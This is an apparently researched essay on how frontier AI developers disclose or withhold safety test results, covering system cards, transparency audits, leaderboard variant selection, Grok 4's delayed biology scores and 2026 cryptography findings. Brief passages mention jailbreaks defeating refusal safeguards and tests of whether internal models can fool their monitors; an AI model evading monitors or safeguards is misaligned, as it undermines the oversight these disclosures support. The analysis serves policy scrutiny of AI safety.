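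"Same version" means only that the company released the version on which it ran its last round of tests. Outside testers often work on earlier ones. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's testers had early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the launch candidates. Google refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for much of the detail about its methods. Readers can follow this chain of documents, but it becomes hard to tell which result belongs to which model.

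Such details can also change after release, as they did for OpenAI's misconfigured health test. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic changed the setting it reported for the model's best result on a simulated business task from "max effort" to "high effort". In September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

Outside testing is less independent than a list of testers suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Google gave testers at most two to three weeks before release. Both companies offer to pay testers and say that payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI reported that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after its own staff were already using the model widely, whereas Meta reported that outside testing of Muse Spark finished before its staff were doing so. Anthropic and Google did not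 report the timing.

An outside test is also different from an outside review of the developer's own tests, which would check the company's data and how it interpreted them. The institute found no sign that any of the nine companies in its index had commissioned such a review. The GPT-5.5 card reports what SecureBio found when it tested the model, but not whether anyone outside OpenAI has checked OpenAI's own biology scores.

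Some tests are missing altogether. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. These trials give the most direct evidence of whether a model makes an attacker more capable, but none of the nine companies ran one on its flagship model in the index. Anthropic had run two for its previous model, Opus 4.6, but reported none for Opus 4.7 and relied instead on expert testers, long tasks and question sets. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and developers now release models every few months. The institute also found no manipulation tests in the GPT-5.5 card and no tests of automated AI research in xAI's.

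Developers sometimes base decisions on evidence other than test scores. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, partly from the trend in its models' general abilities and partly from the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. It published task scores as context but did not base the decision on them. This may well be sensible, since a model can do well on short tasks and still be a poor researcher, but outsiders can't repeat that kind of judgment, however many scores the company publishes.

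Unreported runs are the hardest omission to measure. None of the institute's 37 indicators covers how many runs a developer discarded. The closest evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, whose database has a field for preregistration, a plan that testers publish before running a test. Readers can compare the runs in that plan with the runs the testers reported. The field is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though this overstates the problem a little because the researchers introduced the field themselves and developers have had little time to fill it in. The researchers also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Every result from tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, lacked a description of the plan and limits the agent worked under.

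Their figures are more encouraging for safety tests, where developers were the only source of results for just 0.8% of the pairings of model and benchmark, compared with 15.1% in agent tests. However, most of the safety benchmarks in such a database are public, so outsiders can run them on any model they can use. They can't run the private biology and cyber tests that developers base release decisions on.

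### How the audits score developers

Several groups have tried to turn disclosure into a score. The two best-known audits give these results for the five companies:

| Audit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
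| Future of Life Institute, information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Stanford CRFM (maximum 100) | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |

The institute gave its evidence to a panel of seven outside experts, who graded each company in six areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to system cards, because they cover the developer's own tests, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and who else was involved. The grades for information sharing are a less reliable guide, because one of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that published all its test results could still lose credit for not endorsing the statement. The institute also acknowledges that it had to assume the companies' official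 reports were true.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its partners, is broader. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, including training data, energy use and the effects of a model after release. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while Meta's score fell by 29 points. The average fell partly because the researchers added items and raised the standard for several others. A low total may also reflect missing information about copyright or electricity rather than about tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often disclose evaluation results but disclose less about methods, third-party involvement and the details others would need to repeat the tests.

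The choice of criteria can greatly change a company's score. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to search public documents on 50 AI models and score how complete they were, at a total cost of under $3. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the score. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest, though it tied for last in Stanford's audit with 14 out of 100. Both audits date from December 2025. I would give Stanford's result more weight, because an automated check of whether documents cover a topic is easier to pass than a researcher's check of whether they contain anything useful.

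*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which contain the rules for interpreting a system card's results. It used 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. With thresholds that vague, a reader can have the full test result and still not know whether the model crossed one. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

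### Two scores for o3

A developer can also publish an accurate score that gives the wrong impression. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems of which no earlier model had solved more than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%.

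Chance doesn't explain the difference. Epoch's score of about 10% on 290 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. OpenAI's score of about 25%, probably on an earlier set of 180 problems, has a margin of about 6 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, better supporting software or a different set of problems. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark scores might differ from those of the December version.

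OpenAI had disclosed part of this in December, when it said that the 25% came from a setting that used a lot of computation. Its chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. But most people remembered the 25%, which came from a system customers could not buy. OpenAI had also paid for Epoch's benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

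### Meta's 27 variants

Readers did at least get both numbers for o3 eventually. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from match results. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

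Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests and collected a further sample from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They concluded that the site had told only some developers that they could test variants privately. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

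Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that privately tests more variants also sees more of the questions Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

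"The Leaderboard Illusion" lacks the scores of Meta's private variants, so it shows that Meta could pick a lucky score but not how much Meta gained. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that they had published their policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The last point is reasonable for a model that the developer abandons, but it doesn't explain why readers shouldn't know how many variants the developer tested before choosing one to release.

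The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version, which ranked far lower when the site added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said that it tried all kinds of custom variants, but the site's operators said it should have made the difference clearer.

### How much the best of 27 overstates

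Luck raises the best of 27 ratings just as it raises the best of 20 test runs. If all the variants were equally good and their errors followed a normal distribution, the highest rating would on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. The gap would be about 1.5 for 10 variants and 1.9 for 20, so the first few extra attempts raise the highest rating most.

In the Cohere experiment, the 95% margin of error was about 21 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 11. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 22 points too high on average. The two identical copies differed by less than that, and the gap was still enough to move one of them past four competitors.

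Singh and colleagues get larger gains in their simulations, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the same arithmetic, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. The random error they measured is too small to produce either gain, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants. Choosing the variant people like best is ordinary product development, and the gain from real differences lasts if the developer releases the variant it tested.

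A reader who sees only the best variant's score can't tell how much of it is luck. Judging that requires the number of variants tested, all of their scores, the margin of error on each, and the rule the developer used to choose. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose scores average 1,250 with a standard deviation of 25, and the best scores 1,300. If random error has a standard deviation of 11, it accounts for about a fifth of the variance (121 out of 625). About a fifth of the winner's 50-point lead over the average is then probably luck, and a better estimate of its true rating is 1,290. If the scores had varied by only 11 points, luck could explain all of the variation, and the best estimate would be the average.

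Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. A simpler remedy is to discard the votes the developer used to choose the winning variant and rate that variant again using new votes. The second rating has no selection bias, though it requires more votes.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer that wants to show that its model is harmless may instead be tempted to report its lowest score. The lowest of 27 runs is expected to be two standard deviations below the true value. If the developer lists every run, a reader can correct for that in the same way.

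## Which dangerous-capability results have developers withheld, and why?

Readers can correct for how a developer chose its runs only if the developer publishes some results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card or any results from its dangerous-capability evaluations, and it didn't publish those results until six weeks later.

### Grok 4

xAI had run such tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, had written on X that it had done "dangerous capability evals". He gave no results. xAI had not made the White House pledge that Google appeared to break, but in Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic,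 a competitor, called the omission "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, answered part of this. The company tested the version it sells to software developers and the version on its website, both with their safeguards removed.

| Test | Developer version | Website version | Human experts |
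|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in biology laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Questions related to biological weapons | 87% | 88% | Not given |
| Questions related to chemical weapons | 83% | 85% | Not given |
| 40 hacking challenges | 43% | Not given | Not given |

xAI described Grok 4's biology as its area of highest concern and said it had put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. With these in place, it judged the overall risk to be low. But it did not date the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether people who used Grok 4 in July had a model with these virology scores and no filter.

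The card also leaves much of Marks's second question unanswered. xAI gave no margins of error, though the hacking score has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way because there were only 40 challenges. xAI relied on outside testing to conclude that Grok 4 was a weaker hacker than a human professional, but it didn't name the testers or give their results. It ran no radiological or nuclear tests, citing government restrictions on both the information and the materials.

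xAI published the virology scores, the results outsiders most needed at launch, after millions of people could already use the model. It gave no public reason for the delay, and none of this shows that it held the results back because they looked bad.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, tested the model itself, so it did not have to rely on xAI's model card. Its *Grok 4* product page reports that the tests found the model less aligned than others Microsoft sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Most of Grok's users, unlike a large deployer, can't run such tests.

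xAI's later cards cover more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) has sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cybersecurity and on manipulation. For Grok 4.5, xAI stated that results came from the final released version unless it noted otherwise, which it had not made clear for Grok 4.1.

### Tests without numbers

Meta wrote in its Llama 4 card that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help someone use chemical or biological weapons, but it gave no scores. The Future of Life Institute compared the main developers' cards in July 2025 and again that November. Its entries for chemical and biological tests differed widely between companies.

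| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: scores, with human and AI comparisons | Claude Sonnet 4.5: scores, for biology only |
| OpenAI | o3: scores, with human and AI comparisons | GPT-5: scores, with expert comparisons |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scores |
| Meta | Llama 4: tests mentioned, no scores | Llama 4: tests mentioned, no method or scope |
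| xAI | Grok 3: nothing found | Grok 4: scores |
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing found | R1: nothing found |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4: nothing found | GLM-4.6: nothing found |
| Alibaba | Not compared | Qwen3-Max: nothing found |

Meta spent about one page of its Llama 4 card on severe risks, compared with 8 pages at Google, 16 at OpenAI and 36 at Anthropic. Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic's card covered two models. But readers could not tell from Meta's page how hard the tests were or how well Llama 4 did on them.

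The omission is more serious for Llama 4 than for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers. Meta released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download a copy and Meta cannot take it back. But outsiders can also run their own tests on a downloaded model, which they could not do with GPT-5's unreleased versions. By 2026 Meta was reporting sample sizes for its newer model, Muse Spark.

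An empty entry is harder to interpret. DeepSeek, for example, may have tested R1 for dangerous biological capabilities and withheld the results, or it may never have run the tests. A developer can clear this up by saying in one sentence what it skipped, and some do. Anthropic reported that it ran no chemical tests on Sonnet 4.5. Google reported that it left two of seven tasks out of an AI research test because they needed internet access, which it considered a security risk.

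### Tests with the safeguards on

Safeguards can also hide an ability from a test. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses, but its safeguards make it refuse 80 of the 100, whether or not it could answer them. The developer can then truthfully report a score of about 14%. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, has a model that scores 70%.

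McCaslin and colleagues describe developers reporting results only for models with safeguards applied. They rely on earlier research and name no company, so this practice is less well documented than the silence over Grok 4. Several developers do report results for models without safeguards. xAI removed the safeguards from Grok 4 for its weapons tests, and Anthropic included "helpful-only" versions of Sonnet 4.5, which lack the usual training to refuse.

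Grok 4's card shows why readers need results both with and without safeguards. With its safeguards on, the model answered at most 1% of thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, even when xAI used jailbreaks. With them off, it scored far above the quoted expert figure in virology. Grok 4 would have looked harmless if xAI had published only the first result, and publishing only the second would have left out the protection that most users encounter.

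Developers now rely more on safeguards to justify releasing a model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped denying that their best models had dangerous biological abilities and began to argue that their safeguards would stop extremists from using them. That argument works only if the filters hold and nobody steals the weights. The most important results are therefore those that show how and when safeguards fail, which are also the ones an attacker would most like to read.

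### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually write a system card when they release a model, so a model that only employees use may never get one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts to publish about such models. It focuses on models that do privileged work, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could damage safety research or pass its faults on to its successors.

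The proposed disclosures include the model's scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, and any jump in ability over the company's public models, for example in hacking. They also include how long the model works without a person steering it, what share of its changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the systems that monitor it. Developers would update the scores after every major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from internal use, but its law does not specify these details.

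Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish short summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. The scores they ask for are easy to supply, since developers already publish them for released models. But the best models score close to the maximum on some of these tests, so the scores may not show further progress.

A larger gap is that the proposal covers deployed models, so a model still being tested could fall outside it, however dangerous its abilities. This became a practical concern in late 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models had also exposed weaknesses in encryption already in use. The public learned of the first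 result because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and of the second because both companies and the government did.

### What STREAM asks for

The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what developers should report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts, including some at frontier developers. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

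- **Threat (3 criteria).** What ability does the test measure, what kind of attacker would need it, and what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks it?
- **Construction and grading (9).** How many questions are there, who wrote the answers, and how reliable are the human or automated graders?
- **Elicitation (3).** Which version did the developer test, which safeguards were on, and how did testers try to get the model's best work out of it?
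- **Performance (3).** What were the average and the maximum, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the developer run the test?
- **Comparison (5).** How well do people do on the same test, and who were those people?
- **Interpretation (5).** What did the developer conclude, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long did staff have to study the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

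A card gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. In one of the standard's model answers, a developer states that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed. The developer registered this rule with an outsider before running the test, so the developer could not change the threshold afterwards.

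STREAM scores measure how well a developer reports a test, so readers have to judge the quality of the test themselves. A developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test or a dangerous model.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. If each criterion is scored by the best practice in any of the three cards, the companies fully met 8 of the 23, partly met 8 and missed 7. No company gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement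 of what evidence would have reversed its conclusion.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had faced a harder answer format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

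OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, had both scored 59% on the virology test when asked to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended asking for every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used and reported its results before that recommendation existed, but a reader who saw only the identical scores would have missed o3's improvement over o1. Grok 4's scores of 60% and 71% are also ambiguous, because xAI did not state which format it used.

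The three cards date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade the cards differently, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their impression is that cards have become more detailed over time.

### No successes in ten attempts

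STREAM's question about the number of runs matters most when a model fails every time. Suppose a developer gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task and reports that it never succeeded. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

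A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could therefore produce this result without extraordinary luck. For 100 failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation of this limit.

An attacker can also keep trying, so the last column below gives the chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts if the model's true success rate equals the limit.

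| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Chance of a success in 20 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

The true rate may well be zero in every row. The limits show only what the test did not rule out, and readers can't calculate them if a card reports "no successes" without the number of attempts.

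The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard. A model that fails one task ten times and a model that fails ten tasks once each would both score "0 out of 10", but the first result is little evidence about other tasks, and the second is little evidence of how reliably the model fails at any one of them. The formula also assumes that attackers use the model as the testers did. If attackers have better tools or more patience, their success rate could be above the limit, and extra runs of the same test would not reveal it. STREAM therefore covers elicitation as well as sample size.

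### Do the reasons hold up?

Developers rarely explain a particular omission. The exceptions in the Seoul text cover risk and commercial secrets, and researchers have suggested other motives.

Information hazards are a good reason to withhold a dangerous question, its answer or a transcript, but a weaker reason to withhold a score. Grok 4's 60% score in virology, for example, contains no instructions. It might attract someone looking for a useful model, so a developer could reasonably delay publishing it for a few weeks while engineers finished a filter. xAI could have given this reason for its six weeks of silence but did not.

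Developers can publish results without revealing hazardous details. OpenAI, for example, has published test questions with the sensitive parts blacked out. Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer loses no marks for omitting details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the model card.

The fear of contamination is that if questions appear online, a later model may learn the answers in training and score well from memory. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and publishing all of them would have made the test much less useful. But Reed and colleagues asked for only one example. A later model that memorised it could gain at most 3 percentage points, and Anthropic could avoid that by dropping the question. Contamination is also no reason to withhold the number of questions, the number of runs or the model's score.

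Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some methods. A developer may have spent months on the prompts and software that get the best results from its models, and a full description would give that work to competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that figures for computing power could reveal a company's research plans or push rivals to speed up theirs. Scores seem less sensitive, because companies advertise them when they are good. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed results that included a large jump in hacking ability. It is hard to see why xAI's biology scores would have been commercially valuable in July 2025 but not in August.

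Delaying public disclosure may be enough to protect research plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers immediately tell regulators how an internal model relates to its public versions, and tell everyone else later.

Legal exposure is the reason with the least direct evidence. The closest is a warning from Charnock and colleagues that a company which admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy could attract regulators' attention. They concede that short public summaries can't remove this risk, but argue that companies still benefit from finding problems before they cause an incident. That is a good reason to look for problems, but a company could find them and still not disclose them.

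The case of Pieces Technologies suggests that developers are realistic to worry that published results could be used against them. The Texas attorney general could challenge the company's hallucination rate because Pieces had advertised one. A vendor that published no rate would have given him less to investigate. The same incentive could lead a frontier developer to describe its tests vaguely rather than publish a number that someone might later call misleading. This explains some withholding but doesn't justify it, because withholding a result to avoid a legal claim also keeps users from learning about the risk.

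### The cryptography findings

The strongest case for partial secrecy came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms.

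The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers), and the companies publicly urged everyone to switch to those standards sooner. They brought their own deadline for switching forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also tightened security around their strongest models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks.

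Here the result itself may be dangerous, because an attacker might use a weakness in encryption without any model, whereas a virology score describes a model. Even naming the algorithm would tell other researchers where to look. Delaying publication also gives organisations time to replace the vulnerable systems. Publishing the method before they had done so would have exposed people who had no way to protect themselves.

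The secrecy also did harm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately. Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described an "information vacuum" that filled with rumours about banks and large parts of the internet. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries broke any algorithm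 or only weakened the assumptions behind it.

Part of the secret may have come out within a day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its older recommendations. He inferred on 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used group of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this. If he is right, skilled attackers could have drawn the same conclusion while system administrators still had no official word on which systems to fix first. But his inference did not reveal how to break the curves, which is what an attacker would need most.

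In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the secrecy also silenced the people best able to calm the public. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised not to discuss them. He fears that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades, which costs more and can take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

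Anthropic, by contrast, published the papers from its 30 November work on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Within days, outside cryptographers had judged the results interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can check the claim about the secret findings in this way. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic could publish safely only because the attack was impractical, but it shows how quickly experts can settle a question when they have the evidence.

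The government's part in the secrecy may grow. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research and a "first look" at significant findings. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had done so in October, which suggests that the NSA was worried at least a month before it warned the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But because the NSA breaks codes, it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret, and outsiders would have trouble telling when that was the reason for secrecy.

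Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods. The case for withholding them will weaken as organisations move to the new standards, but it won't disappear once they have all moved. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a published method could help them read messages sent years before the switch.

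## Would developers publish unfavourable results without a legal duty?

xAI withheld Grok 4's test results for six weeks, which economists who studied disclosure in the early 1980s would not have expected. They argued that a seller who knows how good a product is will disclose it without any law, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst. Later economists worked out when that argument fails, and some found that a legal duty to disclose could reduce the information the public gets.

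### Why silence should give a bad product away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

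Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five vendors have sepsis models with AUCs of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and none publishes. Buyers assume each model has the average AUC, 0.70. The vendor with 0.80 gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the other four to 0.675. The vendor with 0.75 then gains by publishing, and so on down the list, until only the vendor with 0.60 hasn't published and buyers know its model has the lowest AUC.

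Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. Buyers respond to any omission with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by reporting everything.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- The seller can prove a claim at almost no cost and can't get away with a false one.
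- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Buyers pay less for a worse product.

Grossman concluded that a disclosure law is unnecessary where these conditions hold. He thought a broad law could do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits would bury the important facts among irrelevant ones. But he asked readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since his result fails when disclosure is costly. He also recognised that a duty might help buyers who don't know what to ask, such as someone buying a house with many possible defects. Similarly, a hospital that has never heard of label leakage wouldn't know to ask about it.

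Grossman expected sellers to offer warranties when quality is hard to prove. Epic could have promised refunds to any hospital where its sepsis model's AUC fell below 0.76. A vendor that expected 0.63 could not afford that promise, so buyers could have taken the offer as evidence that Epic expected at least 0.76. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't use warranties more.

He thought competition encouraged disclosure, because good sellers want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. Hotz and Xiao later found an exception. When products differ in several ways, better information can make buyers more willing to switch, which starts a price war. Even a seller with a good product may then prefer that nobody publishes information about quality.

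### When buyers can't tell whether a test took place

Milgrom acknowledged that the buyers in his model have an unusual ability to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Real buyers often can't tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no result. Dye (1985) used this uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why company managers withhold news that would cost them nothing to release.

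A small example shows how it works. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. Each developer has a test result with probability *p*, and a developer with a result below some level *x* stays silent. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no result, and their products average 1/2. A share *px* are hiding a result, and their products average *x*/2. The average quality of the whole silent group is

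[(1 − *p*)/2 + *px*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *px*]

A developer whose result is exactly *x* must do equally well by publishing, which earns *x*, and by staying silent, which earns the group's average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

*px*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* = (1 − *p*)/2

| Chance that a developer has a result | Developers hide results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
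|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | Unravelling is complete |

Even the perfectly rational buyers in this example can't make developers disclose bad results. When half of developers have results, buyers value a silent developer's product at 0.41. This undervalues the products of developers who have no result, which average 0.50, and overvalues those of developers who are hiding one, which average 0.21. Even when 90% of developers have results, about a quarter of that 90% stay silent.

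Buyers are better off if they can find out that a test took place. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information, and found that the firm hides less as they become more likely to find out. xAI's safety adviser gave outsiders this kind of knowledge by saying that the company had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4. They could then ask why xAI had not published the results.

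To discount selectively reported results, buyers also need to know how many tests were run. In another version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer, who knows how many facts there are, assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. Someone who assumed that Meta had tried only one variant on Chatbot Arena, when it had privately tried 27, had no reason to discount its best score.

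### Are people suspicious enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender had disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped partway. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

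Even a few trusting buyers can let developers hide many poor results. Suppose every developer in the earlier example has a result, which ought to lead to full unravelling, but a fifth of buyers treat silence as a sign of average quality, 0.5. The rest correctly work out the average quality of the silent group. If a developer can charge each buyer what that buyer will pay, it hides any result below 0.17. If half of buyers are that trusting, it hides any result below 0.33.

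Some buyers may not realise there is anything to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) modelled a monopolist whose product may have a harmful effect that only some customers know to worry about. The monopolist was less likely to disclose when a larger share of customers was unaware.

Hospital purchasing teams have more expertise and more at stake than most laboratory participants, but they get little of the feedback that made receivers in the experiment more sceptical. A hospital that didn't run its own check could have used Epic's sepsis model for three years before the Michigan study appeared without learning how many patients the model missed.

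### How a duty could discourage testing

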